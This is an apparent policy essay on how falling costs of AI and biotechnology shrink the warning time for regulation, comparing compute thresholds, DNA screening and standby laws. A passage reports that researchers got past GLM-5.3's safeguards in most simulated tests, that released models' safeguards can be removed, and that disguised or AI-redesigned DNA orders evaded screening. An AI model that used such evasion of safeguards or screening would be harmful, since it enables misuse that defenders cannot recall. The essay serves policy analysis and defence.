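| Price of the task | Number who can pay if a = 1 | Number who can pay if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | 100 |
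| $1 million | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

The price falls by the same factor in every row, but of the people who can afford the task at $1,000, 90% could not afford it at $10,000 if *a* is 1, and 97% could not if *a* is 1.5. An official who counted possible buyers when the price was $100,000, halfway through the fall, would find 1% of the final number if *a* is 1 and 0.1% if *a* is 1.5.

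Real markets are less regular than this. Power laws describe large budgets better than ordinary ones, and many people who can afford something don't want it. The rise can also be steeper than in the table, because people often value a thing at about the same amount. If 10 million people would each pay between $8 and $12 for an app, cutting the price by a third, from $12 to $8, could bring in nearly all of them.

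### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled how AI spreads as it gets cheaper to train. Training is the costly stage in which a developer builds a model by running enormous numbers of calculations. Their model has two steps:

1. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* computing operations, so b = f_h(i). The function f_h improves as chips get cheaper.
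2. Those operations produce an AI model with performance *p*, so p = f_a(b). The function f_a improves as researchers find better training methods.

Together, these give:

**p = f_a(f_h(i))**

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a fixed capability as its cost falls. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget can buy more.

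The paper's cost figures are now old, but they show how large the access effect can be. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year.

In a hypothetical example, a dangerous capability first becomes possible at $100 million, and its cost then falls 3.8-fold a year. A large company with $100 million to spend can afford it immediately, a smaller company with $1 million can afford it after 3.5 years, and an individual with $10,000 can afford it after seven. By then, the large company can buy with its $100 million what would have cost $1 trillion at the start, so it may well have found other dangerous capabilities that nobody else can afford yet.

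The biggest spenders therefore usually encounter a new danger first, and the delay before others catch up gives warning. Leaders have also tended to lengthen that delay by spending more. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly about $100 million training GPT-4 by 2023.

The warning is useful only if the leader notices the danger, and Pilz and colleagues point out that developers who don't test rigorously may learn of it only after the public has the model. They also describe two situations in which leaders lose their advantage. The first is when performance on a task reaches a ceiling, which lets smaller actors catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. The second is when a specialised system needs little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing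 as GPT-3.

### From $10 million to $1,000

Someone who uses a finished model pays only to run it, not to train it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest running cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

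For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

At 13-fold a year, a task that costs $10 million today would cost about $770,000 after one year, $59,000 after two and $4,600 after three. The time it takes to reach $1,000, a ten-thousandfold fall, is:

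**log(10,000) ÷ log(13) = 3.6 years**

Across the five histories, the main law came a median of 15 years after the first demonstration, and never less than five. Legislators can move faster once they start. The *Take It Down Act* became law 11 months after it was introduced. Even at that speed, they would have to introduce a bill while the task still cost about $10,000 to pass it before the price fell to $1,000.

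Roodman and Bye found, however, that the cost of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first and about 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily over those two years and then holds, the $10 million task takes 4.2 years to reach $1,000 instead of 3.6. But after two years it costs about $28,000 instead of $59,000. A government that needs those first two years to notice the problem would be worse off than under a steady fall.

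Other estimates show a slower fall. *The Price of Progress* puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by only 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models work through problems at greater length and customers pay for the extra computing.

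| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time from $10 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, average | 13-fold | 3.6 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5 to 10-fold | 4 to 5.7 years |
| Roodman and Bye, rate after two years | 4.7-fold | 6 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 12.6 years |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | Never |

These estimates differ partly because Roodman looked for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu tracked prices across the whole market. The lowest price matters more for a dangerous capability, since a person who wants it can look for the cheapest model. But Zhu's result is a good reason not to assume that a long, difficult project gets cheaper as fast as answering an exam question does. Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks that models might have seen in training changed the yearly fall in price by 0.49 log points, so any single figure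 is uncertain.

The power law turns a rate of price decline into a period of warning:

**years of warning = log(users at mass access ÷ users when officials notice) ÷ (a × log(yearly fall in price))**

Suppose officials notice a technology when it has 10,000 users, and mass access means a million users. The price of a ready-made camera drone fell 15-fold between 2008 and 2013, or about 1.7-fold a year. If *a* is 1, that rate gives 8.5 years of warning. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the warning is 1.8 years when *a* is 1 and 1.2 years when *a* is 1.5.

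### When access arrives in one step

These calculations assume that the price falls gradually. But people can also gain access in a single day, when a company adds a feature to a free app, as X did with Grok, or publishes a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a test report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users can also remove a released model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model.

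A recent case is software that can plan and carry out a complete cyberattack. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks of this kind by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected security teams. By August the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's AI testing centre also published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities in September.

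For an outsider, the price of this capability didn't slide from millions of dollars to thousands. It was unavailable at any price, and then it was a free download that needed a rented computer. Nobody plotting prices would have seen that coming, but somebody tracking the usual delay between closed and open models might have. Several groups now measure it:

| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
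| Raschka | General ability, best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest delay: Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Epoch AI used its own index of general ability. For hacking, AISI reports that the delay is now shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a figure near the top of AISI's current range.

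*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged longer on the private ones. Developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to what open models can do on unfamiliar work.

All these delays are counted from when the public could first use a closed model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that could see those models would get more warning than these figures indicate. Even so, ten months is less time than the *Take It Down Act* took to pass with almost no opposition.

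### What cheap advice can't replace

Cheap AI doesn't make every task it can explain cheap, because some tasks also require equipment, materials and practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

The volunteers spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone tried five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. The tasks resembled the steps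 for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the volunteers how to do them, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

AI seems to have helped with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 55% for the others, and finished about six days earlier. The AI group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Across all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps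 because hand movements are easier to learn from video than from text.

The formula for the cost of a usable result shows that the barrier remained high. Attending all the sessions took 156 hours, worth $3,120 at $20 an hour. About 6% of people succeeded, so each success cost about $53,000 in time, not counting the laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied.

The trial is weaker evidence against a large effect than its headline result suggests. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI models are also about eighteen months old now, and users have had time to get better at questioning them. On the other hand, the volunteers worked on separate tasks in a ready-made laboratory, so someone starting from nothing would have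 faced more obstacles.

Materials have their own price trends. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which charged very roughly $10 per letter of a gene in the early 2000s, $1 by 2009 and 10 cents by 2017. The price of a 1,000-letter gene therefore fell from about $10,000 to $100. Ordering a gene also spares customers much of the skilled work of assembling it. But the price fell a hundredfold over about 15 years, which is only 1.4-fold a year, and it has fallen more slowly since. At the earlier rate, a ten-thousandfold fall would take 30 years.

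The price of DNA sequencing, which reads DNA instead of making it, has fallen much faster than the price of synthesis. Roodman and Bye use sequencing as one of their comparisons and estimate that AI prices have fallen four times as fast. Those sequencing figures can't be used to judge the price of synthesis, although both trends are often described as the falling cost of biotechnology.

When a project has several costs, the one that falls most slowly limits how much cheaper the whole project can get. Suppose a project needs $9 million of expertise that AI could supply and $1 million of laboratory work. If the price of the expertise falls 13-fold a year, it will be $900 after 3.6 years, but the project will still cost about $1 million. If *a* is 1, ten times as many people will be able to afford it, compared with 10,000 times as many if the laboratory work had become cheaper at the same rate.

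### When one early use is too many

In most of the five histories, governments could afford to wait because each separate harm was small. A robocall scam costs its victim some money, and a crashed drone rarely kills anyone. Late laws left many people worse off, but legislators could count the complaints, see what was going wrong and write a law that fitted the problem. The cost of learning this way is:

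**harm before the law = number of harms that prompt action × size of one harm**

If legislators act after 10,000 frauds of $100 each, victims have already lost $1 million. But if a single use of a technology could do $1 trillion of damage, acting right after the first use could still be too late to prevent a loss of that size.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but if billions of people could, somebody would. Governments did control real nuclear weapons early, but even this is not a clean counterexample, because Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act after two bombs had destroyed cities.

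A clean safety record also gives little comfort when access is growing fast. Suppose each actor who can afford a dangerous capability has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster with it in any year. If 100 actors can pay at the start, the price falls 13-fold a year and *a* is 1, the risk grows like this:

| Year | Price | Actors who can pay | Chance of a disaster that year |
|---|---|---|---|
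| 0 | $10 million | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 | $770,000 | 1,300 | 1.3% |
| 2 | $59,000 | 17,000 | 16% |
| 3 | $4,600 | 220,000 | 89% |

The falling price would have given a government better warning than the safety record. The first two years in the table would pass without a disaster almost 99% of the time, so a government that waited for evidence of harm would almost certainly have none, even though a disaster would be likely two years later.

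The assumption that every actor is equally dangerous is probably wrong. The first to afford a costly capability are mostly governments and large companies, which have more to lose and are easier to watch than a lone individual. The early years are therefore safer than the table implies, and even less useful for predicting what happens once access spreads.

Failed attempts at dangerous projects may prompt a law before one succeeds, but only if someone notices them. Such projects rarely succeed at the first attempt, and the low success rate in the biology trial suggests that there would be many failures. A failed attack or a small accident may give governments the focusing event they need while doing tolerable harm. But a botched experiment in a private laboratory may leave no trace.

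A different reply is that defences get cheaper too. Pilz and colleagues argue that the companies with the best models could use them to protect everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Something like this happened in 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that the security teams with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became widely available.

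How well this works depends on how quickly a defence reaches the people who need it. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in days, though even that can be too slow. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use about $1,000 of computing to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the fix was public but before users received it. In biology the delay is much longer, because a vaccine or drug needs trials, factories and people to administer it, none of which gets 13 times cheaper every year.

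Acting early also has drawbacks, since many feared disasters never happen. Scientists relaxed their limits on recombinant DNA when the expected dangers didn't appear, and a stricter law might have delayed useful medicines for years. The argument from catastrophic first use therefore justifies controlling a technology that is getting cheaper only if one use could do enormous damage, defenders couldn't respond in time, and the remaining barriers of skill and materials are also falling. Experts disagree about which AI capabilities meet all of those conditions, and the biology trial shows how hard it is to test even one of them.

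## Can rules be ready before the price falls?

To act early, a legislature has to define a danger while only a few organisations can produce it. The legislature can't yet count users or victims, so it has to measure something else. For AI, lawmakers have mostly chosen the amount of computing used to train a model. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, and models trained with more computing are usually more capable.

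### Three laws that count operations

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rough formula:

**training operations = 6 × weights used for each word × words of training text**

Training a model on 20 trillion words takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations if the model uses 100 billion weights for each word.

That is just enough to bring it under the strictest part of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

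These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026).

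California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

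New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the Act before it took effect, uses the same two thresholds but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced its enforcement team on 17 November and has opened registration for large developers.

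| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
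| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The legislature | The legislature |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The state laws may not last, because a House proposal would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

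### How a fixed threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. If the requirement falls *r*-fold a year, then:

**operations needed after t years = operations needed at first ÷ r^t**

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, which makes *r* about 2.8, so threefold is a reasonable round figure. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate. It has efficiency doubling every 16 months, so *r* is about 1.7. The table applies both rates to a capability that first needs just over 10^26 operations.

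| Years later | Operations needed, threefold fall a year | Operations needed, halving every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

At either rate, a new model with this capability can fall below the California and New York thresholds almost immediately. It falls below the European threshold after 2.1 years at the faster rate and 4.4 years at the slower one.

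Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, points out the opposite problem, that more companies will cross a fixed threshold as they buy more computing. Both problems can occur at once, in which case the law would cover companies whose models had become ordinary but miss small models with the capabilities that had alarmed legislators.

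The rules may already miss some capable models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking abilities. The company's published figures for its earlier GLM-5 imply about 7 × 10^24 operations of initial training, below all three thresholds. Later training would add to that total, and GLM-5.3 may have needed more. But Z.ai reported revenue of about $43 million for 2024, so it would probably avoid the main duties in California and New York however much computing it used.

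A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An earlier version of New York's bill covered some distilled models, but the final definition doesn't mention them.

California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

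### Who can move the threshold

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute, though Parliament or the member states can object. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only make recommendations. It invited comments until June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and the first report is due by 1 January 2027. If legislators act on the report immediately and a new threshold takes effect in January 2028, 27 months will have passed since the governor signed SB 53. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will have dropped about twelvefold in that time.

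California twice came close to a more flexible system. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a state agency to update the definition every year from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained that the bill's supporters gave up that power and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

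The vetoed bill also had a price test, which would have worsened the erosion. A model counted only if its training cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If those prices halved, a model that cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and fall outside the law, even though it would be just as capable and more companies could afford to build it. New York's Act, as first signed, also used compute costs, but the amendments replaced them with the revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

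Legislators could instead write a threshold that automatically falls by two-thirds each year. It would still cover the original capability, but after four years it would apply to training runs 1/81 the size. If the number of possible buyers grows in proportion as costs fall, 81 times as many organisations could afford such a run. Regulators would then have to supervise hundreds of small organisations under a rule designed for a handful of large companies. A compute threshold can therefore give regulators a few years to prepare, but it can't control a capability permanently.

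### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories mostly buy custom DNA from a few dozen specialist companies, which gives governments a chokepoint. In 2006 a journalist at the *Guardian* drew attention to it by having a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address. In 2010 the US government published voluntary guidance for sellers, which works roughly like this:

1. Software compares each order with genes from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
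2. If it finds a close match, a specialist judges whether the sequence could be harmful.
3. The company checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company refuses the order and contacts the FBI.

By the time the guidance came out, the price per letter of DNA had fallen about tenfold since the early 2000s, but there had been no known attack using ordered DNA. An industry group has similar rules, and its members say they have about 80% of the world market. A buyer who wants to avoid the checks can try companies outside the group.

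Cheaper DNA makes voluntary screening harder to sustain. If the checks cost an average of $5 an order, that would have been about 0.5% of the price of a 1,000-letter gene in 2009 and 5% in 2017. As prices fall, a company that skips the checks gains a bigger advantage over one that doesn't.

Buyers can also disguise an order. The 2010 guidance covered pieces of at least 200 letters, so a customer could buy shorter ones and join them. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Some companies may have trusted the customer because the orders were in a biosecurity organisation's name. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

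Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory, and for at least fifteen years after the first guidance, sellers in the US, Britain and the EU could legally skip it. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, much as the NIH had used its funding to enforce the rules on recombinant DNA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. In early 2026 US senators introduced a bill that would require sellers to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

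Meanwhile, screening orders is becoming less effective because some laboratories now make DNA on site with benchtop machines instead of ordering it from a company. US guidance from 2023 asks manufacturers to build screening into these machines, but officials would have to watch every owner instead of a few dozen sellers. Screening is still worth having because it is a cheap way to hinder unskilled attackers, but it would have been easier to make compulsory when DNA was expensive and the cost of checking was a small part of the price.

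### Laws that wait for a measurement

Legislators pass a standby law in advance, and it takes effect when some measurement reaches a set level. They can pass it without agreeing that the danger has arrived, as long as they agree on what would show that it had.

World trade rules include a standby measure triggered by a falling price. Under the 1994 *Agreement on Agriculture*, some countries can charge an extra duty when the import price of certain farm goods drops more than 10% below a fixed reference price. If the reference price is $100 and a shipment arrives at $70, the importing country can add 30% of the $20 drop beyond the first $10, or $6. The duty is optional. Nearly forty members reserved the right to charge it, but few have done so often.

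The EU's *Digital Services Act* of 2022 imposes stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires platforms to publish their user numbers every six months. The shopping site Temu opened to EU customers in spring 2023. The Commission designated it as subject to the stricter duties in May 2024, and they applied four months later. That is far quicker than passing a law, though enforcement took longer. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, to X, in December 2025, more than two and a half years after designating that platform.

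A law that applied whenever a price had "fallen tenfold in three years" could switch off once the price settled at a very low level, because it would measure the fall rather than the price itself. Extended unemployment benefits in the United States had the same flaw. Since 1970, the country has paid extra weeks of benefit in states where unemployment is both high and well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 crash, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so the second condition threatened to end the payments while people still needed them. In December 2010, Congress let states compare with three earlier years instead.

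Suppose an AI law took effect when a dangerous task cost less than $100,000. If the cost started at $10 million and fell 13-fold a year, it would reach the trigger in 1.8 years. An agency that measured the cost once a year might not notice until it had fallen to about $7,700. A price trigger would also give no warning if a company published a model's weights and the cost to outsiders fell overnight.

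SB 53 has a trigger based on test results. Large developers must define the dangerous capabilities they will test for and say what precautions they will take if a model has them. The state can fine a company that breaks its plan. Cheaper training doesn't weaken this trigger, because it depends on what the model can do. But the developer decides where to set it, and companies below the revenue threshold don't need a plan.

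Clear examples of a duty to report falling costs are hard to find. The platforms' published user numbers and California's annual review are similar. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to report what it would cost someone else to reproduce a dangerous capability.

Review dates work best when the reviewers can change the rules. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, first required countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments had to review the limits at least every four years, and they could tighten them by majority vote without each country ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. The treaty shows how a modest first rule can become strict within five years, though it isn't an example of early control, because CFCs were already cheap and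 common. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, which helped.

### The case for waiting

Legislators who write rules early often target the wrong thing. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, at first carrying a red flag. Legislators were thinking of heavy steam engines, but a version of the rule still applied to the first petrol cars until 1896. Two early American laws also worked poorly. The 1992 law on digital tape exempted computers, and the Supreme Court struck down the main part of the 1996 ban on computer-generated images.

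Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, gives a general reason to expect such mistakes. He thinks regulation is more likely to fail when a technology is "inchoate", meaning far from fully developed and still able to change in unpredictable ways. Regulating it may block a valuable line of development or forbid something that users have come to see as normal. He concludes that governments should regulate such technologies "differently and probably less". Yet he also calls the precautionary principle, which favours limiting a possible danger before anyone has proved it, the best framework for deciding how to regulate them, so he is less opposed to early action than his conclusion suggests.

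A second objection is that when a rule delays a technology, people lose its benefits in the meantime. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 that slow US approval of mobile phones and voice mail had cost consumers billions of dollars a year. These losses are easy to overlook because people rarely complain about lacking a service that doesn't exist yet.

Early rules can also protect established companies. A compliance cost of $2 million a year is 0.4% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 20% for one with sales of $10 million. California and New York mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from the main duties, but those developers are the most likely to build a cheap version of a dangerous capability later.

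The most precise argument for delay comes from the economics of investment. A company that can postpone building a factory has something like a financial option, because it can wait for more information and avoid an expensive mistake. A legislature is in a similar position if a law would be hard to repeal. Suppose a law costs society *C* in lost benefits, the technology has a probability *p* of being harmful, and the truth will be clear in a year. Acting now costs *C* for certain. Waiting costs *C* plus the first year's harm, *d*, but only if the technology proves harmful. Waiting is therefore better if:

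**p × (C + d) < C**

Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of causing harm, the harm would be $2 billion in the first year, and a law to prevent it costs $10 billion. Waiting then has an expected cost of $3.6 billion, compared with $10 billion for acting now. If the first year's harm would be $40 billion, waiting has an expected cost of $15 billion, so acting now is better. The two options cost the same when the first year's harm would be about $23 billion.

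This argument depends on evidence arriving in time and on the law being harder to reverse than the harm. A legislature can repeal a law with some effort, but nobody can recall a published model or revive people killed in an attack. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar point about the environment in 1974. If development would permanently destroy a valley, the chance of learning more is a reason to leave it alone. Waiting for information can therefore justify delaying either the law or the technology, depending on which mistake would be harder to undo.

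### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a mathematical model of the second case. Each sector of an economy can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, and some sectors that had switched would then be unable to switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt it only when:

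**extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lasting loss**

Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so more sectors should switch. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is at first a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using it would be stuck, with yearly damage of one to five times what the sector produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Their equations then give these results:

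| Year | Remaining belief in a disaster | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth should eventually spread more slowly. They assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too soon, because they would bear only part of the damage from a disaster.

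The decades in the table shouldn't be taken literally, since Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain their inputs are. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. That doesn't fit robocalls or hobby drones, where officials learned from complaints and sales. If hardly anyone uses a technology, a decade without incidents is little evidence that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could speed up learning or add to the risk. They also note that faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse directly.

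A separate tax on each sector could correct the companies' incentives, but officials would need to know in detail what damage each sector might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a simpler rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where a disaster would do limited damage could adopt the technology freely, and the most dangerous ones would have to wait until a fixed date. They prove that some version of this rule is better than no regulation. The rule still requires officials to know in advance which uses are the most dangerous, and if Gervais is right, that is hardest to judge while a technology is unfinished.
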